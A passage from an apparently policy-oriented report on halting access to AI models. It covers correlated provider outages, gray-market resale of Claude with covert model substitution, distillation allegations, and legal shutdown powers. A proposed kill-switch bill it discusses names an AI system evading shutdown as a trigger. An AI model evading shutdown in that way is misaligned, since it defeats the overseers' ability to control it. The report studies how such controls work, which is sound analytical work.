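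The Memphis failure may connect two of the three. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok, apologized to its "impacted compute partners" but didn't name them. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. But SpaceX has more than one data center in the area, and Anthropic hasn't said that its infrastructure issue was there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that morning.

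Some users on X suggested that the failure then spread to OpenAI because people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT. OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a rush. Daily News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Experience Concurrent Outages Triggering Reliability Debates* says an OpenAI incident commander called the fault internal and isolated, but gives no source. OpenAI's status page marks the incident as having a published write-up, which is the most likely place to find a fuller account.

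The timing also fits poorly with the theory that users displaced from Claude overloaded OpenAI. OpenAI's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, whereas automatic failover would have moved traffic within seconds or minutes. People switching by hand might have taken longer, and more Americans were starting work as the morning went on. A routing error could also have combined with a rush of users, since a provider that can reach only part of its capacity can serve fewer new users. But no company statement quoted in the coverage confirms the theory, so it is unproven.

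The evidence that users moved to Google is slightly better. Tauschek, citing Ars Technica, notes that complaints about Gemini and failures of its API rose sharply between about 7:45 and 8:15 am. ChatGPT's routing error occurred at almost exactly the same time. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* adds that Google acknowledged a problem with newly created API keys, which people rushing to switch would have needed. But Google reported no general Gemini outage, and some complaints may have come from people who blamed the wrong service.

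In an earlier ChatGPT outage, Claude and Gemini had only minor spikes in traffic and mostly stayed stable, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. Large providers can evidently absorb the extra traffic from some of a competitor's outages. They may do less well when two or three competitors fail on the same workday morning.

### Why several suppliers can fail together

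Cursor, which offers models from several labs, was also disrupted on 3 September and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude. Extra suppliers help most when they fail independently, so a shared data center or network can remove much of the benefit.

Suppose a firm has accounts with three providers, each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If instead half of each provider's downtime comes from a fault in something they share, that fault stops all three 0.5% of the time. The table shows how long the firm would have no working provider in a year in each case.

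| Providers the firm can use | Independent failures | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| Two | 53 minutes | 44 hours |
| Three | 32 seconds | 44 hours |

With the shared fault, the first backup halves the firm's downtime and the second barely reduces it further. Even with all three providers, the firm is without AI about 5,000 times as long as it would be if they failed independently. Both columns are based on the assumption that any provider still running can take the firm's traffic, so they understate downtime when a large provider fails.

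Customers often can't tell what infrastructure their AI providers share. On 23 July, faulty maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers disrupted traffic in and out of one region, causing errors at OpenAI. After service first recovered, the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of requests meant to overwhelm a system) caused a second wave of disruption (OpenAI, 2026). Any other AI company that relied on the same network in that region might also have had trouble. A sudden wave of displaced customers could conceivably set off similar defenses even at a provider with plenty of spare chips.

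A deliberate halt can reduce other providers' capacity if it shuts down a company's data centers rather than only its models. If SpaceXAI withdrew Grok, Anthropic could keep using the chips it rents in Memphis. But if a government shut down SpaceX's data centers there, Anthropic would lose capacity just as Grok's users were looking for another model.

### What outage records can tell

Ookla's study is the best-known evidence that AI services are failing more often. It covers 3.72 million reports that Americans made on Downdetector about four AI services and two cloud services from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted 51 major disruption days in the first three months of 2026, compared with six in the same months a year earlier. Most of the increase came from Claude, which had 39 of the 51, while Gemini had seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two, according to Broadband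 Breakfast.

These are counts of complaints, not measured downtime. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026), the threshold is ten times a service's own median. A service that normally gets 20 reports a day would therefore pass it at 201, while one that normally gets 1,000 would need more than 10,000. A fast-growing service can also pass it more easily because a fault of the same size now affects more people. People sometimes report an outage when the fault is in their own connection.

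The companies' own records show a smaller difference between Claude and ChatGPT. IsDown's *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026) counts 24 official incidents at Anthropic, totaling about 89 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totaling about 45. IsDown warns against comparing providers of such different sizes. Incidents also vary in severity, so a few requests or nearly all of them may fail during an hour of "incident time". In September, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* put the companies' reported downtime over the previous 90 days at about eight hours for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website.

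Official records also have gaps. IsDown found no official incidents at Google Gemini or xAI in January, which could mean that nothing went wrong or that the companies didn't publish their incidents.

These totals don't show whether providers tend to fail together. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, using the outage histories that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to the end of August 2024. They checked how often one service had an outage on the same day as another.

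They saw no correlation between different companies' services and concluded that customers can use one as a backup for another. Their figures for the two main chatbots are less reassuring. ChatGPT had an outage on about 11% of all days, but on seven of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24%. If the two had failed independently, we would expect about three shared days. Part of the excess is probably because both companies had more incidents on weekdays, and seven days is too few to support a firm conclusion.

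The two labs' APIs, which matter more to routers, show no such pattern. OpenAI's API had an outage on only one of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. Chu and colleagues also note that Anthropic and Character.AI both relied on Google's cloud but never had outages on the same day. Services that use the same cloud company evidently don't share every fault, since a big cloud has many regions and separate systems.

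Products from the same lab were much poorer backups for each other. Anthropic's chatbot had an outage on 24 of the 25 days when its API did. OpenAI kept its products more separate, and its API had an outage on about half of ChatGPT's outage days.

The study predates the large routers and Anthropic's lease in Memphis, so providers may be more closely tied now. It also compares days rather than hours and can't show whether one company's outage caused another's. Incidents peaked between 8 am and 4 pm Pacific Time, and that pattern probably still holds. Competitors are also busy during those hours, so customers are likely to need a backup when providers have the least spare capacity.

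### Hours and weeks

Accidental outages are usually short. At each of the three companies that Chu and colleagues studied, more than 90% of incidents ended within 10 hours. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks. A shortage that long is easier to manage in some ways, because providers have time to change who gets capacity and what they charge for it.

The remaining providers can ration by lowering limits for everyone while protecting hospitals or emergency services, much as O'Brien and colleagues proposed for a lab restricting its own model. Work that isn't urgent can also wait until night. If every provider's load in the invented market halved overnight, the halted provider's 20 units would fit easily into the other two providers' 45 spare units, but the shortage would return each morning.

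Higher prices would also reduce demand. Customers would have to cut their use by about 6% for 75 units of capacity to serve 80 units of demand. If each 10% rise in price reduced use by 5%, prices would have to rise by about 12.5%. The increase would probably affect small customers more than large firms with fixed-price contracts. Some customers would switch to smaller models, which need less computing per answer. If the 20 displaced units of work moved to models that needed half as much, they would take up 10 of the 15 spare units.

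Adding capacity takes longer. Even restoring existing servers can take hours. When a routine update disabled some of OpenAI's servers in June 2025, engineers began rebuilding them at 2 am and didn't fully restore service until 3 pm. Getting new chips takes months, but a lab willing to delay its next model could move some chips from training to serving customers within weeks.

The chips the halted provider was using might be the largest source of extra capacity. If the halt applied only to the lab, the cloud companies that had rented it those chips could offer them to its competitors, and after a few weeks much of the lost capacity might be running other models. If the halt also closed the data centers, the chips would stay idle, and the shortage could last until competitors had installed new ones.

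## Gray-market resale of access

After a lab closes a customer's account, the customer may still be able to buy access from a gray-market reseller, who sends the requests through accounts that are still open. Resellers lose access to a closed-weight model once the lab and every host it licenses stop running it. They can still take customers' money and answer with a different model, and customers often can't tell.

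### Suppliers, resellers and their customers

Qian gives the fullest public description of this market in her May 2026 article on the resale of Claude in China. Merchants register accounts in bulk or get them from other people, then supply them to resellers. The resellers pool these accounts, spread customers' requests across them and take payment in yuan through Alipay or WeChat. Their customers include programmers, companies that run internal software on Claude, and developers who build Claude into their own products.

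Some customers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A programmer at the end of this chain may be paying a seller who has no account with Anthropic and doesn't know who does.

Volunteers keep public lists that rank the better-known resellers by price and uptime, and many smaller ones come and go. Selling AI services without registering them is illegal in China. Qian says most resellers go unpunished, but the risk grows with the size of the business. That gives operators a reason to stay small, which may help explain why there are so many resellers.

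### Why the tokens are cheap

According to Qian, resellers usually charge 70 to 90% less than the official prices. Many charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, a discount of about 86% at about seven yuan to the dollar. Chinese developers explain such prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals," meaning that a reseller profits from the same customer in three ways.

Resellers profit partly by selling access they got cheaply or for free. They use free trial credit, other people's unused allowances, school and company discounts, and flat-rate subscriptions split among several customers. Some accounts also come from people who paid with stolen cards. Qian says it is difficult to verify how large a share these make up.

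Resellers can also deliver less than the customer paid for. A reseller can send a request for Claude Opus to a smaller Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model, then label the answer as Opus. It can also make customers use more tokens. If it keeps moving a customer between accounts, the cache is lost, and the customer no longer gets the lower rate for repeated text.

Losing the cache can cancel the whole discount. In the earlier example, resending an agent's 200,000-token transcript cost 10 cents with a cache and $1 without one. A reseller with an 86% discount and no working cache would charge 14 cents each time.

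The third source of profit is the customers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, and transcripts of a coding agent at work are good material for training another model. Several Chinese developers claim that resellers make their real profit by selling these logs. Qian says it is still unverified whether resellers systematically collect and sell the logs, and to whom.

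Anthropic has since made a similar claim. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleges that proxy operators often save users' exchanges without the users' knowledge or consent, and that labs Anthropic doesn't allow to use Claude buy these records. Anthropic competes with those labs, so independent confirmation would still be useful.

### The CISPA audit

Zhang and colleagues, whose definition of a reseller appears near the start, found the resellers they studied by looking at researchers' code. They began with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects from those papers that used language model APIs, 21 sent requests to at least one reseller. The team then searched GitHub for other code that used the same web addresses, collected any new reseller addresses in that code, and repeated the search until they found no more.

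Researchers have identified 17 gray-market services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some AI labs restrict access to their models. The most widely used service accounted for more than 5,900 citations.

Anonymous individuals run most of the services, so customers have little recourse if something goes wrong. Two services shut down while the team was taking its measurements, and four had closed by the time it wrote the paper. The paper gives no reason for the closures. The team didn't contact any resellers, because doing so might have changed the services it was studying.

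It then tested three popular resellers, which it calls A, E and H, between September and December 2025. It bought access to eight models from each and sent the same questions to these 24 endpoints (each is one model at one reseller) and to the labs' official APIs.

On competition mathematics and advanced science questions, E scored an average of 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs, H 6.46 points and A 9.81. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers.

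Some of these resellers charged the official price or more. Reseller A charged the official price for GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash, while reseller H charged 9% extra for GPT-4o-mini. Some customers are evidently paying for access they can't get officially rather than for a discount. Across the 24 endpoints, a higher price relative to the official one didn't predict more accurate answers.

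Qian describes this as an audit of 17 services, but the team tested only three and says its measurements don't extend to the other 14.

### What a fingerprint can prove

The team used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer in recognizably different ways. It converts the answers into a list of numbers, calculates the Euclidean distance between that list and the one stored for each model in its database, and picks the closest model as the match.

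An endpoint fails if its closest match isn't the model the reseller advertised. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, the 45.83% reported in the paper. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 25% greater than the official API's.

| Model advertised | Closest match | Endpoints | How the match compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 | Much weaker |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | Weaker |
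| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 | Weaker |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 | Lacks the reasoning mode |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | 2 | Newer |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 | Stronger |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 | Stronger |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 | Another version of the same model |

The substitutions at the first six endpoints in the table look like attempts to save money. The next four endpoints matched a newer or stronger model than the customer had ordered, which a reseller trying to cheat would be unlikely to provide. The reseller may have stopped offering the older model and sent requests for it to the nearest one it had. A reseller may also buy from another reseller without knowing what that supplier does. Zhang and colleagues therefore use "deceptive model claim" to describe the product, and say a mismatch doesn't establish what the operator intended.

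LLMmap's match can also be wrong. When the team tested it on endpoints they had set up with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With 24 honest endpoints, we would expect fewer than one false alarm, so false alarms can't explain most of the 11 failures.

A particular match can still be doubtful. At A and E, LLMmap's closest match for the supposed GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but its score on the mathematics test was only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap can only match endpoints to models in its database, so these endpoints may have been running a model outside it.

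A model can pass the test and still perform poorly. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers but got less than half its official score on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money, though wrong settings or shortened prompts might have a similar effect. The scores at the three resellers were almost identical, so a shared supplier may be the cause.

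The team also compared the spread of answers from each endpoint with the spread from the official API. The two differed by more than chance would explain in 40 of 66 comparisons. Reseller A accounted for 19 of those, H for 14 and E for only seven, out of 22 comparisons each, so a customer of E could often get something close to the official model.

### What a reseller can sell during a halt

What a reseller can deliver depends on which copies of the model are still running.

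| What stops | What a reseller can still deliver |
|---|---|
| One customer's account | The real model, through other accounts |
| All of the reseller's accounts | The real model, once it has new accounts |
| A closed-weight model, on the lab's own servers only | The real model, if the reseller has accounts at a licensed cloud host |
| A closed-weight model, on every host | Only a different model |
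| An open-weight model, on the lab's own servers | The real model, from another host or the reseller's own machines |

The third row is a realistic possibility. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that networks reselling Claude spread their requests across cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's API.

One case in Anthropic's September report shows on a small scale that such access still depends on which models Anthropic keeps available. A researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude had chosen to use an older model, Sonnet 4. After Anthropic deprecated it, the first step in retiring a model, the researcher switched to Haiku 4.5.

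The reseller in the fourth row has a strong reason to substitute another model. Customers may have prepaid, and refunding them costs more than sending their requests elsewhere. Many wouldn't notice the switch. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that reseller H appeared to be selling as GPT-4o-mini. It scored 42.93% on science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was much clearer on competition mathematics, at 3.33% against 14.44%. A customer with everyday questions might use the wrong model for weeks without noticing.

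Reports that a withdrawn model is still on sale are therefore poor evidence that a halt has failed. Even a passed fingerprint test isn't enough. Suppose 100 resellers keep advertising a model that no host is running. All 100 must be answering with something else, but a test that misses 5% of substitutions would pass about five of them. Someone who publicized those five results could convince people that the model had leaked.

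If the lab and every licensed host have stopped serving a model, a reseller can't supply it unless somebody has stolen the weights. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, every host appears to have complied, so a reseller who claimed to offer it the following week was probably selling another model. Nobody seems to have published a test of what resellers delivered in those weeks.

Limiting a model to approved customers may also keep it out of this market. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy the capabilities of Mythos 5, which the public can't buy, while Chinese labs have targeted its publicly available models. Anthropic can only report the attempts it detected, but an absence of attempts would make sense, because a reseller can't stock up on accounts for a model that almost nobody has permission to use.

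### Kimi requests that went to Claude

The resellers in the audit sold other models under the names of well-known ones. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of the reverse, presenting Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi models.

Anthropic says it saw Moonshot forward nearly 300,000 customer requests, mainly to Claude Opus, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the period as ten days. Each account averaged only about 56 requests, so closing any one of them would have barely reduced the traffic.

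Anthropic also believes that Moonshot used the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. It makes similar accusations against DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi. Moonshot declined to comment, and the other two didn't respond to a request for comment sent outside business hours.

Press reports differ on whether Moonshot told Kimi's users that their requests were going to Claude. NDTV Profit says it didn't. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, says Anthropic wrote in its detailed account of the case that it doesn't know. In one example, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working passwords, which Anthropic received.

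Two days earlier, on 8 September, the US government had made a broader accusation in an advisory on distillation from the NSA (National Security Agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory names six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say the companies routed millions of requests to US models across different accounts and platforms, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports. China's Commerce Ministry has said such accusations have "no factual or legal basis."

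If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some people who thought they were using a Chinese alternative to Claude were actually using Claude. Halting Claude would have affected them too, though Moonshot could presumably have gone back to using Kimi. The share of Kimi's traffic that was forwarded is unclear, so the allegation doesn't show that Kimi depends on Claude.

A firm that tests Kimi on Moonshot's own service can't be certain which model answered, which complicates comparisons. The firm can avoid this problem with Kimi's open-weight models by running the downloaded weights on its own machines.

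### Bans, ownership rules and identity checks

Labs try to keep barred customers out by restricting who may open an account and closing accounts that break the rules. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region such as China. The rule applies wherever the organization operates. Qian says the rule closed a gap that had let Chinese-backed firms abroad keep their access.

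An ownership rule probably works best on established companies, which have registered owners and a reputation to protect. It can do little about an anonymous reseller that opens accounts under other people's names. Neither Qian's article nor Anthropic's reports on distillation say how many firms lost access.

Anthropic's identity check of April 2026 requires a government-issued photo ID as well as the selfie. Anthropic runs the check for certain uses and when its systems flag an account, so most users never see it. Qian mentions in her acknowledgments that she could still use Claude in mainland China without triggering the check. Her experience suggests that it misses some people it is meant to stop, but doesn't show how well it works on those who have to take it.

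In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the labs bought access from proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the labs harder to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that whenever it banned an account in such a network, a new one replaced it.

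Anthropic said it had built software to detect coordinated activity across accounts, begun sharing technical details with other labs and cloud companies, and tightened verification for educational, security research and startup accounts. It gave no figures for how well these measures worked.

Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is more than nine times the total it had reported for all three labs in February. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day, so the controls introduced by then apparently weren't keeping large buyers out.

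Anthropic can sometimes see more than Qian's description suggests. Requests arrive from the reseller's address, but Anthropic still receives their text. It describes one account that turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. From the messages, Anthropic could distinguish one customer who had used Claude to write a grant application for virus research. By then Claude had already done the work, which took about an hour. Anthropic's report doesn't name the customer.

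The operator of that relay had also logged in through some of the same intermediary servers as an account farm that Anthropic had banned. Closing the farm's accounts evidently didn't stop everyone connected with it from operating, though the report doesn't make clear whether the ban or the relay came first.

### How quickly a banned reseller comes back

Qian's claim that suppliers can set up a new service within hours of a ban seems plausible, but the evidence is mostly about accounts. Anthropic agrees that new accounts replace banned ones. The legal website Just Security says this happened within hours, but it was retelling Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic's February post gives no timeframe.

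Four of the 17 resellers in the audit closed while customers' software still depended on them. The operators may have reopened under other names, or run out of money or accounts. Their customers have to find another reseller, change their software's settings and check the answers again, and they may lose any prepaid credit.

The other 13 were still running. The search began with papers from 2024, so some of these resellers had probably been in business for more than a year. If bans regularly forced resellers to close and start again elsewhere, few of the old addresses would still have worked. It seems more likely that resellers deal with most bans by replacing accounts, and that their customers notice at most a slow or failed request.

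Poor service doesn't count strongly against Qian's view either, since she describes model swapping herself, but it does mean that restored access is often worse than what the customer lost. Besides the wrong models, Zhang and colleagues found that in about a third of their comparisons, response times varied more than twice as much as on the official API.

How much this matters depends on the customer. A hospital or a bank could hardly rely on an anonymous seller that may read its data and change the model without notice. A student who wants cheap help with code may not mind. Someone with a harmful purpose could try several resellers until one provided a capable model, and reseller E's results suggest that this might not take long. Account bans are therefore likely to be least effective against determined people with harmful purposes, who are the most important to stop.

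A lab can't count on a ban keeping a model from such people for long while everyone else can still buy it. Public rankings of resellers already include uptime, and Anthropic knows when it closed large groups of accounts. Comparing the two would show whether resellers go down after a mass ban, and for how long.

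## Whether routers, hosts and resellers can be made to stop too

Resellers survive account bans because other routes to the model stay open. Closing those routes would require hosts, routers and resellers to act along with the lab. A contract is enough to stop some of these companies. Others would probably act only on a government's order, and some resellers have no identifiable operator.

### What each company can switch off

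| Lever | Who can use it | How fast | What customers can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's contracts with cloud hosts | The lab | Hours, judging by June 2026 | Other labs' models |
| Closing a model's endpoint at one host | The host | Probably minutes | The same model at other hosts |
| Delisting a model on a router | The router | Probably minutes | The same model from a host or another router |
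| Closing a reseller's accounts | The lab or host that issued them | Minutes, after finding them | The same model through new accounts |
| Closing a reseller's business | Authorities in its country | Unknown | Other resellers |

The estimate of hours is based on Amazon's cloud division, which announced about four hours after Anthropic received the US directive that it was cutting off Fable 5. Anthropic presumably spent part of that time deciding what to do. Amazon also had little reason to resist, since its own researchers had reported the problem. A host that depended on a popular model for revenue might be slower.

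Some cloud companies can do more than close an endpoint. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. In principle, a company in that position could stop a lab's own service by withdrawing the machines. Doing so would also stop any harmless models on those machines, and the lab would probably sue.

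It may be easier to act against the large companies that resellers depend on than against the resellers themselves. Alipay, WeChat and Taobao could remove the Chinese sellers that Qian describes, whose trade is already illegal in China. But the Chinese authorities may see little reason to help an American lab keep Chinese users out. They might be more willing if the halt was meant to address a danger to China too.

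### A large router as a control point

If OpenRouter delists a model, everyone who buys it with OpenRouter credits loses access at once, and nobody has to find those customers first.

A router can also cut one customer off from many labs at once, which no single lab can do. A firm that loses its OpenRouter account loses that route to more than 400 models, whereas one that Anthropic bans can still open an account with OpenAI.

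Routers could even limit displacement. During a halt, a lab could return 451, the web's status code for material that is unavailable for legal reasons, and routers could agree not to send those requests to another model. They would need to know which replacements the halt covers, because a lab that withdraws one faulty model generally wants its customers to move to a sound one.

However, customers can easily leave a router. A programmer who has an account with a host can send requests directly to that host by changing the address and key in an application. Customers who use their own provider keys through OpenRouter already have such accounts.

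A self-run gateway is even harder to control because it has no central operator. OneAPI's developers publish the program, but they don't forward anyone's requests and can't delist a model for every organization that runs it. They could release a version that blocks certain models, but users could keep the old version or, since the program is open-source, remove the block.

OpenRouter carried only about 1% of worldwide AI use in mid-2026, by the lower estimate. Halting access there could therefore stop many small customers quickly, but would do little to stop a large firm or a determined person. It may matter most for open-weight models, because a single delisting can cut OpenRouter's customers off from dozens of hosts, including foreign ones that a government can't order to stop.

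### Whom a US export order binds

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, tell a specific company in confidence that it now needs a license, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license," News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

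The government addressed its letter only to Anthropic. The cloud hosts stopped offering the models at Anthropic's request, so the government relied on Anthropic's contracts to stop access to the other copies.

BIS can issue such a letter quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress had questioned whether the department could skip the review and public notice they believed the law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

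To cover several labs this way, Commerce would need to send each one a letter. The members of Congress asked whether it planned to, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models.

A published rule could cover every lab at once. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, once it had worked out which technical features made a model worrying. All developers would then know where the threshold was. A rule would take longer than a letter, since somebody would first have to define and measure the capability.

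Whether export controls can apply to a router depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein distinguishes a model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. A control on weights could apply to labs and hosts, which have copies, but a router has no weights to send abroad. If access is an export, a router that sells access to a foreign customer might need a license too.

Commerce took the broader view in June, on doubtful legal grounds. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, never its weights, architecture or source code. The regulations also exclude compiled programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can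 sometimes work out a program's source code from the compiled version. That exclusion weakens one possible reply from Commerce, that access is as good as a release because someone can use enough answers to train a competing model.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown thinks the need for such a bill suggests that BIS doesn't have that power yet. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order a week before the government lifted the controls.

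Americans lost access under the June order only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. If labs build reliable controls, the next order might leave Americans with access. Fewer bystanders would lose service, but an American who wanted to misuse the model could still do so.

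### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. National authorities handle most other enforcement under the Act, but the Commission has exclusive authority over these models, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a company comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has found, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." The Commission can make these requests where "necessary and appropriate," and it can fine a company that ignores one.

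These requests go to "providers," which the Act defines as companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. That covers a lab, but probably not a cloud company that only hosts the lab's model or a router that forwards requests to it. As in the United States, the lab would have to get its hosts to stop serving the model.

The Commission could send requests to several labs, including foreign labs that offer their models in the EU, but each lab would have its own case. Before sending a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the lab. If the lab offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the lab's promises binding and close the matter. The AI Office can skip the dialogue, but Article 93 sets no emergency timetable. A request would concern the EU market, so a European customer might still find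 the model through a reseller abroad.

### A proposed US shutdown power

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give the government a more direct power. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model, end users' access or suspend particular accounts. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January.

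The bill doesn't mention routers or resellers, but its definition of a covered company is broad. It covers any company that runs an AI system costing more than $100 million in computing to develop, or a system that incorporates one. The company must also offer the technology to others, for example through an API, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

Large cloud hosts would probably qualify. Whether OpenRouter does could depend on what counts as "gross revenue." At the August average price of about 50 cents per million tokens, its October traffic would have cost customers roughly $395 million, and its own 5% share would be about $20 million. Over a year at that pace, customers would spend $4.7 billion but OpenRouter would keep only about $240 million, so it could be above or below the threshold. Most resellers and small hosts of open-weight models would be far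 below it.

The table compares the four powers.

| Power | Lab | Host | Router | Customer | Several labs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export letter | If it receives one | If it receives one | If it receives one and access is an export | Possibly, if it gives foreign staff access | One letter each |
| Published US export rule | Yes | Yes | Only if access is an export | Possibly, if it gives foreign staff access | Yes |
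| EU Article 93 | Yes | Probably not for another company's model | Probably not | No | One request each |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | If large enough | If large enough | Unclear | Only if it sells a large AI product itself | One order each |

When Homeland Security writes rules for covered companies, the bill would require it to consider a range of measures, including moving work that depends on a model to "a backup system or an earlier version." Lieu and Moran evidently see some switching of this kind as a way to limit the harm from a shutdown. A company under an order would also have to notify operators and users where practicable. A lab could notify OpenRouter, but it wouldn't know most of OpenRouter's customers, so OpenRouter would have to pass the warning on.

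### Stopping one capability at three labs

Suppose the US government wants to stop people from using AI to find exploitable flaws in software. Three American labs have closed-weight models that can do this, and one Chinese open-weight model can too. For this example, 25 American companies and 15 foreign ones host the open-weight model.

| Recipient | Orders | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
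| The three labs | 3 | Withdraw the models or block the function everywhere |
| Three large cloud companies | 3 | Close their copies even if a lab's instruction is late |
| American hosts of the open-weight model | 25 | Stop serving it |
| Websites that distribute its weights | 2 | Remove the files |
| American routers | 5 | Stop forwarding requests to its foreign hosts |

That makes 38 orders, plus requests to foreign governments to stop the other 15 hosts. The government could issue three fewer orders by relying on the labs' contracts with the cloud companies. If all three cloud companies also host the open-weight model, one order to each could cover both that model and the labs' own models.

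Some labs may not need an order to stop. Mayer Brown reports that another AI developer agreed in June, at the government's request, to release its new models first to a small group of partners. But a lab that stops voluntarily loses customers to any lab that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others to stop first.

Finding a law that covers every recipient is harder. Export letters could go to the three labs, subject to the dispute over access, but wouldn't require them to stop serving Americans. Export law is even less suited to open weights, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available and this model wasn't made in the United States. The Kill Switch Act would apply only after certain incidents, not merely because a model had a worrying capability. Those incidents include an AI system evading a shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths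 or $100 million in damage.

Executive Order 13873, an older order on foreign technology, might fit the American hosts better. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that it is a poor basis for the Fable 5 restrictions because it targets imports from foreign adversaries, but a Chinese model running in an American data center looks more like an import. However, a law protects "informational materials" from such controls, and a court might decide that published weights qualify.

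To estimate how much access would remain if one lab halted, suppose the three labs receive 40, 30 and 20 of every 100 requests for this work, and hosts of the open-weight model receive the other 10. Suppose also that when a model stops, 80% of its requests move to the remaining models, which have capacity for them.

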